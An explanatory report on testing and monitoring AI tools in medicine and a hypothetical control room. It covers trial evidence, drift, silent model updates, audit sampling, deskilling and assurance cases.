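LungIMPACT, the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, tested whether changing the order of a reading queue helps patients. Five English hospital trusts used AI to look for abnormalities in chest X-rays that family doctors had ordered. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reading. Readers could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the change in priority.

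| Median time from X-ray | AI-ordered queue | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The trial covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer. Reports clearly came sooner, but it is unclear whether the later steps did. The 95% interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, roughly a week either way, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

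A report that arrives 13 hours sooner makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan and a clinic appointment. The hospitals performed only 172 CT scans on the same day as the X-ray, although national guidance prefers a same-day scan when an X-ray looks suspicious. Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, that the bottleneck was "everything that happens next". An earlier trial by some of the same researchers combined immediate reporting by radiographers with same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial had only 49 cancer cases, but the contrast suggests that hospitals gain more from an early report when they can act on it immediately.

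The interim results had looked better, and in 2024 the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported them under the headline *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. A hospital that bought the software because of those results would have paid for a benefit that the full results did not confirm.

Equipment can stay unsafe long after an operator opens a report about it. Suppose a tool cuts the wait for an urgent report on a faulty pump from 25 minutes to under 7. If the only repair crew is an hour away, the pump still runs hot for more than an hour. Testers therefore need to record both when an operator opened the report and when the crew made the machine safe.

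### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, successfully used AI scores to route work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

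The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, which here meant that the new method would not increase interval cancers by more than 20% compared with the old one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
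|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The other figures come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

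The trial showed that using AI was not much worse for interval cancers, but it did not establish whether it was better. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, and the upper end is just inside the 20% margin for counting as not much worse. News reports that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12% therefore overstated the result.

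Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have found some of the other extra cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those would hurt patients without benefiting them. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish them.

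MASAI's rule is safer than letting the fault-report tool close routine reports, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The score also automatically set the number of readers, so the reduction in work did not depend on a busy person responding to an alert. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement in detection came from this rule and how much from the marks on the images.

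The control room could copy the approach by having one operator read each routine report and two read each urgent one. That would save time only if two operators currently read every report. In the invented room, the team reads each report once, so the change would add work.

### Alerts for patients who are getting worse

Rapid response teams are critical care specialists who go to the bedside when a ward patient's condition worsens. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, began sending them alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic's prediction tools have performed modestly in outside tests, so this programme is a good test of whether an imperfect score can still help.

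The hospitals put much of their effort into the response to alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee first checked how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. The most serious alerts went to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software also withheld alerts for patients who were already receiving intensive care or had triggered a similar alert in the past six hours.

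The researchers compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The rapid response team was called in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

This result is encouraging, and the teams had good reason to visit these patients, since nearly a quarter of them had been dying. But the two groups of patients differed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, and that adjustment can only account for differences the hospitals recorded.

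The extra team visits seem too few to explain the whole fall in deaths, which is another reason for caution. About 12 more patients in every 100 received a visit and 4 or 5 fewer died, so more than a third of the extra visits would have had to prevent a death. Some patients who would have been visited anyway may have been seen sooner. Rutgers Health also credits staff education and greater awareness, and one of the researchers said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm."

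The way the researchers selected patients could also have exaggerated the benefit. A patient counted as high-risk if their score passed a threshold, and the score depends on what staff enter in the record. If nurses began measuring vital signs more often, more patients with a brief, mild problem might have passed the threshold. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if the programme saved nobody. The public account doesn't show whether this happened, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule it out.

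Other studies used better comparisons. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes one with 2,740 patients in which the software sent alerts to some hospital units and generated but withheld them for others. Researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose units received alerts with flagged patients from the same period whose units did not. The hospital did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in their staff or patients.

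*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These groups are probably much alike, except that only patients above the threshold trigger an alert. The study covered 9,938 patients in one hospital, and HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk* reports a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care. The design provides stronger evidence that the alerts themselves made a difference, though only for patients near the threshold.

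That study counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, along with transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At RWJBarnabas, more calls were part of the intervention. Both choices are reasonable, since a call can mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they failed to prevent one. Deaths are easier to interpret. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated an earlier programme that linked a different model to rapid response teams. It found that the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than in a comparison group (95% interval 10% to 22%).

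In Copenhagen, a model that outperformed the dispatchers changed little. The hospital programmes suggest that a less accurate score can accompany better outcomes if a skilled team reliably comes to the bedside in response. The control room may benefit from deciding who answers each flag, and how quickly, before paying for a more accurate model.

### Later versions and different sites

A trial tests one version of a tool. The LungIMPACT hospitals kept their software unchanged throughout the trial, and MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. MASAI published its main result in January 2026, almost five years after the first women took part. By then, version 2.1 existed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on past examinations. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and version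 1.7 to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the two versions' results were practically the same.

A screening programme could reasonably expect the newer version to work at least as well, but its effect on radiologists cannot be measured from past images. For example, if it gave the highest score to more healthy women, more examinations would need two readers and the programme would save less work.

Results may also not carry over to other places. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that MASAI took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more by giving up the second reader. LungIMPACT's disappointing result could differ in a hospital with a CT scanner available next door. Before relying on a trial from elsewhere, the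 control room's managers could compare its staffing, mix of faults and repair times with their own, then run a silent trial to check the tool's accuracy on their reports.

### When accidents are too rare to count

MASAI's researchers planned to enrol 100,000 women to find out whether interval cancers, which affect fewer than two in 1,000, had risen by more than 20%. Serious accidents in control rooms are much rarer. If a tool doubled the rate of such accidents from one to two per room every ten years, a trial that split its time equally between working with and without the tool would have to run until about 70 accidents had happened to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

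That would take roughly 470 years of operation, such as 47 rooms for ten years. About 47 of the accidents would happen with the tool and 23 without it, so the trial would cause about two dozen accidents to prove that the tool was dangerous. No responsible company or regulator would let it run that long. The problem is more severe in aviation and nuclear power, because their worst accidents are rarer and can kill many people at once.

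Consent is also difficult. Patients could opt out of MASAI and LungIMPACT, and only one person opted out of LungIMPACT. Families living beside a gas pipe cannot opt out of the control room that monitors it, and passengers on the same aircraft cannot choose different air traffic control. A randomised trial is easiest to justify when informed people are unsure whether the tool helps, existing safeguards stay in place, and someone has the power to stop the trial early. MASAI had a safety check after 80,000 women, with a minimum acceptable cancer detection rate.

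Even where trials are feasible, few developers of medical AI have tested its effect on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, the American medical regulator, had been tested this way. According to HealthDay (2026), only 2.5% of the devices had links to registered prospective trials. Cost is one likely reason, since *AI as an intervention* describes randomised trials as expensive and recommends silent trials as a way to learn more before starting one.

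When accidents are very rare, testers can count warning signs instead. A control room might count urgent reports that wait more than fifteen minutes, and an air traffic service might count aircraft that come closer together than the rules allow. These events happen often enough to compare within months, but they are useful measures only if reducing them also reduces accidents. LungIMPACT cut the time to a report by 27%, but patients were not diagnosed any sooner. Similarly, a control room could open reports faster without preventing any explosions.

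Extra safeguards make a live trial more acceptable, but they also change what it measures. A company might have a second operator read every unflagged report while the trial runs. That operator would catch most of the urgent reports the tool missed, and the trial might end without a serious delay. If the company then moved the second operator to other work, the tool would keep missing about 88 urgent reports a year, with nobody assigned to find them.

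## Monitoring after deployment

When the trial ends and the second operator moves to other work, the control room loses its best source of information about missed reports. Managers then have to judge the tool from whatever staff record during their ordinary work.

### What a control room can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as report length and empty fields | A broken connection, a new form, an unfamiliar machine | Minutes to days | Familiar words that now describe a more dangerous situation |
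| Scores and the share of reports flagged | A threshold that no longer suits the cases | Days to weeks | A rise in missed urgent reports |
| Overrides of flags and suggestions | Bad advice, or operators who no longer trust good advice | Days to weeks | Errors in reports that nobody opens |
| Outcomes, such as what crews found | Real catches and misses | Hours to years | Faults that nobody inspected |
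| Incident reports | How a particular failure happened | After harm or a near miss | Events that nobody noticed or linked to the tool |

Managers can learn little about missed emergencies from the quickest signals, though these are easy to collect. At the middle threshold, the tool flags about 585 of every 10,000 reports, and only 90 of those are urgent. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the number of flagged reports would drop to 545 over six weeks. That number typically varies by 20 or 25 in either direction by chance, so a supervisor could easily overlook the change.

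Operators rightly override about 85% of the flags. If they begin to override 95%, the tool may be raising more false alarms, or tired operators may be dismissing real emergencies. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides and excessive alerts as warning signs, but someone has to check a sample of the dismissed flags to learn which explanation is right.

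Staff complaints can reveal a problem before any statistic does. The University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The model had not necessarily become less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and that even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward.

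### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the data or the practice that makes earlier test results unreliable. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes three forms. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, for example when technicians start dictating reports instead of typing them. Label shift is a change in how common urgent cases are, for example during a storm. Concept drift is a change in what the same input means. If the company removes a backup pump, "pump 4 running hot" becomes an emergency, even though the wording of the report hasn't changed.

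*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of Google's breast-screening software at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. The software's thresholds were based on mammograms from about 2016. At one screening service, it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human readers. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with 5.3%.

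After about two weeks the team changed the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. The human rate was then 4.7% at both. The team had wanted the software to exceed the first reader by no more than two percentage points, so the change met the target at the first service but missed it by a wide margin at the second.

The AUROC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the software still ranked the mammograms well, but the old threshold no longer suited the new ones. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer X-ray machines, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become more selective. In the older data, the software had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

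The team used recall rates to adjust the thresholds because they did not yet know the outcomes. In their earlier test on old mammograms, they had followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening missed. Recall rates also varied so much from week to week that a slow drift would have been hard to see.

Some monitors can detect drift before outcomes are known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients in Toronto to build one for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The monitor compares the model's outputs for patients from the latest 14 days with those for earlier patients, and tests whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. With those changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell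 by 0.12.

The same monitor raised no alarm when two hospitals upgraded a test for heart damage. It also found no shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, although the 14-day window showed one in April 2020. A monitor like this would not detect the removal of the backup pump, because the reports and the tool's scores would look the same as before.

Drift can be so slow that a hospital would hardly notice it from one month to the next. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed about one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

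Not every model gets worse. Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of cases, and *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that this finding covers 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The often-quoted figure does not mean that 91% of the tools in hospitals will decline.

### When the supplier changes the model

If the fault-report tool sends each report to a language model run by another company, that company can replace the model overnight without any change to the control room's own software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists other changes with the same effect, such as rewording the model's standing instructions or updating the documents it retrieves information from.

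Even small differences between model versions can disrupt the software that reads their output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude models in which one version wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data and another wrote code in the wrong programming language. If the control room's software is programmed to recognise the word "urgent" and the new version outputs "high priority", the software might file the report as routine.

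In the same test, one model wrote a database function that passed every check, then failed a security check on the same task the next day. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without notice. But language models can give different answers to the same question, so this single failure may have been due to chance. Testers need to run each case several times before they attribute a failure to an update.

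*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to compare versions. Testers run the old and the new version on the same stored cases and calculate

D = (cases where the outcome changed) / (all cases tested).

D can be low even when an update causes a serious problem. Suppose the new version changes 120 of 10,000 labels, so D is 1.2%. It removes 100 false alarms but marks another 20 urgent reports as routine. Total errors fall from 505 to 425, but missed emergencies rise from 10 to 30. *RADE* therefore treats D as a way to find cases to inspect, and recommends scoring correctness separately. D also stays at zero if the labels are unchanged but the tool now recommends a dangerous action.

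Change control, the set of rules for approving, testing and recording changes, normally begins when someone in the organisation requests a change. A supplier's release involves no such request, so it may not trigger change control. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI system as soon as the supplier changes its model, and reinstating it only after it passes a new validation. Systems in the two highest risk tiers could not get a waiver.

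That rule is strict for a control room whose crew depends on the tool, because suddenly suspending it in a storm could be more dangerous than the update. A better arrangement is a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice before retiring it, so that the control room has time to run the new version silently beside the old one. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends a plan for returning to the earlier version if the new one fails.

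Medical regulators face the same problem of repeated approvals. The FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan, describing future modifications and how they will test them, so that not every update needs a new application. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises repeating all the original tests whenever developers refine a model. For the control room, that would include retesting the crew's response whenever the wording of the suggestions changes.

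### How the tool changes its own evidence

The tool influences the outcomes that would otherwise settle many of these questions, because crews repair the machines it flags and may never look at the others. The table uses the same 100 urgent reports throughout, of which the tool flags 90, and varies only what counts as an urgent fault in the records.

| What the records count | Counted among flagged | Counted among unflagged | Measured sensitivity |
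|---|---|---|---|
| What each machine really needed | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Breakdowns, when prompt repairs prevent 60 of them | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Faults that crews found, when they inspect few unflagged machines | 90 | 2 | 98% |

If operators judge the tool by whether equipment breaks down, faster repairs make it look worse because they prevent breakdowns it correctly predicted. Judging it by what crews find has a different problem: the fewer "routine" labels anyone checks, the fewer of the tool's misses are found, and the better it looks.

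In medicine, a prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct, but nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could affect a whole group. Suppose a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts certain transplant patients below that limit, so they never receive ECMO and more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not be able to tell from its data.

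### A harmful model can keep its accuracy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. Their example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only those with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

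With invented numbers for 200 patients, the result could look like this.

| | Slow-growing: survivors of 100 | Fast-growing: survivors of 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The second AUROC compares each of the 80 survivors with each of the 120 patients who died, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them, only the survivor had the slow-growing tumour, as the model predicted. In another 4,000, both patients had the same kind of tumour, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though 20 more patients have died.

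A falling AUROC is hard to interpret because it can fall whether a model has helped or done harm. If a company starts inspecting the machines that the model rates as high-risk, and the inspections prevent breakdowns, the AUROC falls. It also falls if the company instead stops inspecting the low-risk machines and they begin to break down.

Calibration does not resolve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model perfectly calibrated before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. If a model predicts a 20% chance that a machine will fail and the crew then services it effectively, the chance should drop below 20%, so a useful model becomes miscalibrated. In the radiotherapy example, comparing the predicted 40% survival with the 20% that followed would at least show that something had gone wrong.

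The proofs cover a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. They do not show how often such harm occurs, but they do mean that a steady AUROC after deployment is poor evidence of safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want organisations to monitor treatments and outcomes instead, and prefer trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model.

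Some of that randomness can continue after the trial. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests periodically setting aside a batch of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. The control room could not ethically hide flags on gas leaks, but it could send engineers to a random selection of machines that the tool marked routine, to get findings that do not depend on the tool's judgment.

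### Why light audits fail

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when software reports X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should still read a random selection of those it calls normal. Hospitals usually find reading errors when one radiologist disagrees with another, and this check disappears when no radiologist reads the image.

The rarer the errors are, the larger that selection has to be. In the control room, ten of the 9,415 reports marked routine are urgent. If auditors read a random fraction f of these reports, they can expect to find 10 × f urgent ones, and the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)<sup>10</sup>.

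| Share audited | Reports to read | Missed reports found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5% | 471 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 942 | 1 | 65% |
| 30% | 2,825 | 3 | 97% |

A 1% audit would find no urgent reports nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 300 urgent reports among the 9,415, so managers might be wrong to take it as good news. A tool that caught 90 urgent reports and missed 300 would have a sensitivity of 23%.

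Even the 30% audit gives only a rough estimate. If it found three missed reports, the true total could plausibly be from 3 to 26. At five minutes a report, the audit would have taken 235 hours over six weeks.

Auditors can find more missed urgent reports by using the scores to choose which reports to read. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one caught seven more urgent reports and added 990 false alarms. Those 997 reports lie just below the current threshold. Reading all of them would find seven of the ten misses, while a random audit of the same size would find about one.

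The other three are among 8,418 reports that the tool scored as clearly routine. These may be the most worrying errors, because they could come from a kind of fault that the tool does not recognise. Auditors therefore still need to read a random sample from this group and weight what they find. If they read one in ten, each missed report they find represents about ten.

Auditors can also work backwards from emergency repairs, or look for machines that generated several reports in two days. This finds misses that became serious, but not those where the crew was lucky. They can also feed the tool old urgent reports with the names and places changed. Three hundred of these would take minutes to run, though they cannot include a type of fault that nobody has thought of.

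However the reports are sampled, auditors should judge each one before they see the tool's label, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to repeat the tool's mistakes. For some reports, they will also need to inspect the machine in person. Auditing a report within the hour, rather than at the end of the month, could prevent an accident as well as improve the statistics.

### Whether operators lose their skill

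The crew's ability can change too, and monitoring only the software would miss this. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

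The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker adds that the department went through major changes during the study.

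Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or make clear how patients came to have a procedure without AI. The patients also differed between the periods. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this makes the decline harder to attribute to differences between the patients. Doctors still found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

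A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill.

| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
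| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the results do not rule out a decline like the one in Poland. The situations also differed, because the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients but not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

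A control room during an outage is more like the Polish centres, because its crew would suddenly have to work without a tool they used the day before. The evidence is still thin, as *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of lost skill and found only the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating. They also suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it.

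van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". Doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next, and this becomes dangerous only if they can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it.

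The control room receives an urgent report every ten hours on average, so an hour without the tool would usually include none. A useful test would need old reports with known outcomes and, for comparison, the crew's results from before they had the tool.

### Few incident reports do not mean few incidents

An incident database contains only events that someone noticed, linked to the software and reported. It leaves out failures that looked like ordinary delays, and it usually does not record how many cases the software handled safely. The Department of Veterans Affairs found no mention of AI in its staff's reports, but its reporting system had no category for AI at the time.

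*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers incident reports insufficient for monitoring because people seldom report problems with medical devices. Suppose that 22 of the 88 urgent reports that the tool misses in a year lead to visible trouble, and that staff trace four of those to the tool and file incident reports on two. If the tool began to miss twice as many urgent reports, the database might receive four incident reports a year instead of two, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The number might also double because a manager had encouraged people to report problems.

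Managers can still learn from a single report how a failure happens, even though they cannot work out from the number of reports how often it happens. For example, one technician's account of a gas leak that the tool marked routine might lead engineers to discover that the software cuts off long reports, a fault that could have affected hundreds of other cases.

### How many tools anyone monitors

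Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a study cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. This figure does not measure how many tools are monitored, because a hospital may monitor a tool that has no plan and a developer may have a plan that nobody carries out.

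Surveys of hospitals are somewhat more encouraging. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to have done so. Hospitals have extended their checks since then. But a hospital can report that it evaluated a model even if it only tested the model once, before launch, and never checked what happened to the patients classified as "routine".

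Interviews suggest that much monitoring is informal. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice in radiology as manual, reactive and ad hoc. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a senior information officer at an American medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The officer said the centre began by asking for a check at least once a year.

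Monitoring is difficult partly because no single organisation has all the information. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and software stability, and hospitals to monitor whether people use the software safely, but warns that separate data systems may keep them from combining what they know. In the case of the fault-report tool, the supplier would see the scores from every customer but none of the repairs, while the control room would see its own repairs but not know that the tool had started to fail in the same way elsewhere.

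An annual check is better than none, but a problem could go undetected for almost a year. If a change doubled the tool's misses the day after a check, the control room would miss about 88 more urgent reports before the next check.

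## Assurance cases that combine the evidence

By this stage the control room could have a hazard analysis, a queue model, test results, an experiment with operators, a live trial and a monitoring plan. Someone still has to decide whether this justifies using the tool. An assurance case sets out the argument and evidence for that decision. Engineers often call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

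### The parts and their origin

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool flags at least 82% of urgent reports". Evidence is a trustworthy record relevant to the claim, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*). The context states where the claim applies, including the software version, the threshold and the number of staff. An assumption is something the assurance case's writers accept without evidence, for instance that next winter's reports will resemble last winter's. A doubt is a weakness they know about and have not removed, such as an experiment with only twenty operators.

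Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram with the main claim at the top. Two common notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN uses the term "goals" for claims and has separate symbols for context and assumptions. For a small case, a table or a page of text works just as well as a diagram.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move away from detailed rules. Regulators began to set goals and let companies show how they met them, because the companies knew their systems best and written rules lagged behind new technology. The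 drawback is that the company seeking approval also writes the argument for it.

### A case for the fault-report tool

The top claim is that using the tool is at least as safe as having the same crew work without it. Four subclaims support this claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classification:** the tool flags at least 82% of this site's urgent reports | Tests on old reports, labelled by what crews found; a silent trial | The labels turn out to be old screening decisions |
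| **Routing:** operators open 95% of flagged reports within fifteen minutes and 99% of the others within an hour | The queue model, then opening times from a live trial | On storm nights, unflagged reports wait two hours |
| **Operator response:** operators act on 95% of correct flags, catch 40% of the urgent reports the tool misses, and refuse unsafe suggestions | An experiment with planted errors, repeated after three months | In the second test, operators catch only 20% of the missed reports |
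| **Continued validity:** staff retest the tool before every update, and would probably notice within six weeks if its sensitivity fell to 50% | A contract that fixes the model version; audits of unflagged reports; practice without the tool | The supplier changes the model and nobody retests it |

The classification subclaim stops at 82% because the earlier test could not rule out a miss rate of 18%.

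The six-week figure depends on the audit. Suppose auditors read a random tenth of the unflagged reports and investigate if they find three or more urgent ones. If the tool still misses 10 urgent reports in six weeks, they will investigate about 7% of the time, a tolerable rate of false alarms. If it misses 50, they will investigate about 89% of the time. They would usually not detect a smaller fall in sensitivity, from 90% to 80%.

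### Whether the subclaims add up

The top claim could be false even if all four subclaims are true. To check the top claim, the company has to compare outcomes with and without the tool.

If operators eventually read every report, the tool helps. At the earlier rates for wrong labels accepted and correct flags dismissed, a crew with the tool overlooks 10 or 11 of every 100 urgent reports, or about 15 if the tool's sensitivity is really 82%. Without the tool, the crew overlooks 20.

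But the result depends on unaided operators recognising 80% of the reports. If they recognised 92%, they would overlook only 8 reports, and the tool would make the operation less safe. The company therefore needs to measure its crew's performance as carefully as the software's. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. It is hard to show that a tool is no worse than a baseline nobody has measured, and matching a poor baseline gives little assurance of safety.

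The comparison also has to keep staffing the same. In the queue model, meeting the routing subclaim would require a crew that can handle about 15 reports an hour instead of 12, and the larger crew would perform better with or without AI.

| Crew's capacity | Urgent reports opened within fifteen minutes without the tool, of 100 | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 reports an hour | 50 | 90 |
| 15 reports an hour | 81 | 96 |

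If the company compared the old crew without the tool to the larger crew with the tool, it would credit the tool with 46 extra prompt openings, although the tool accounts for only 15 of them.

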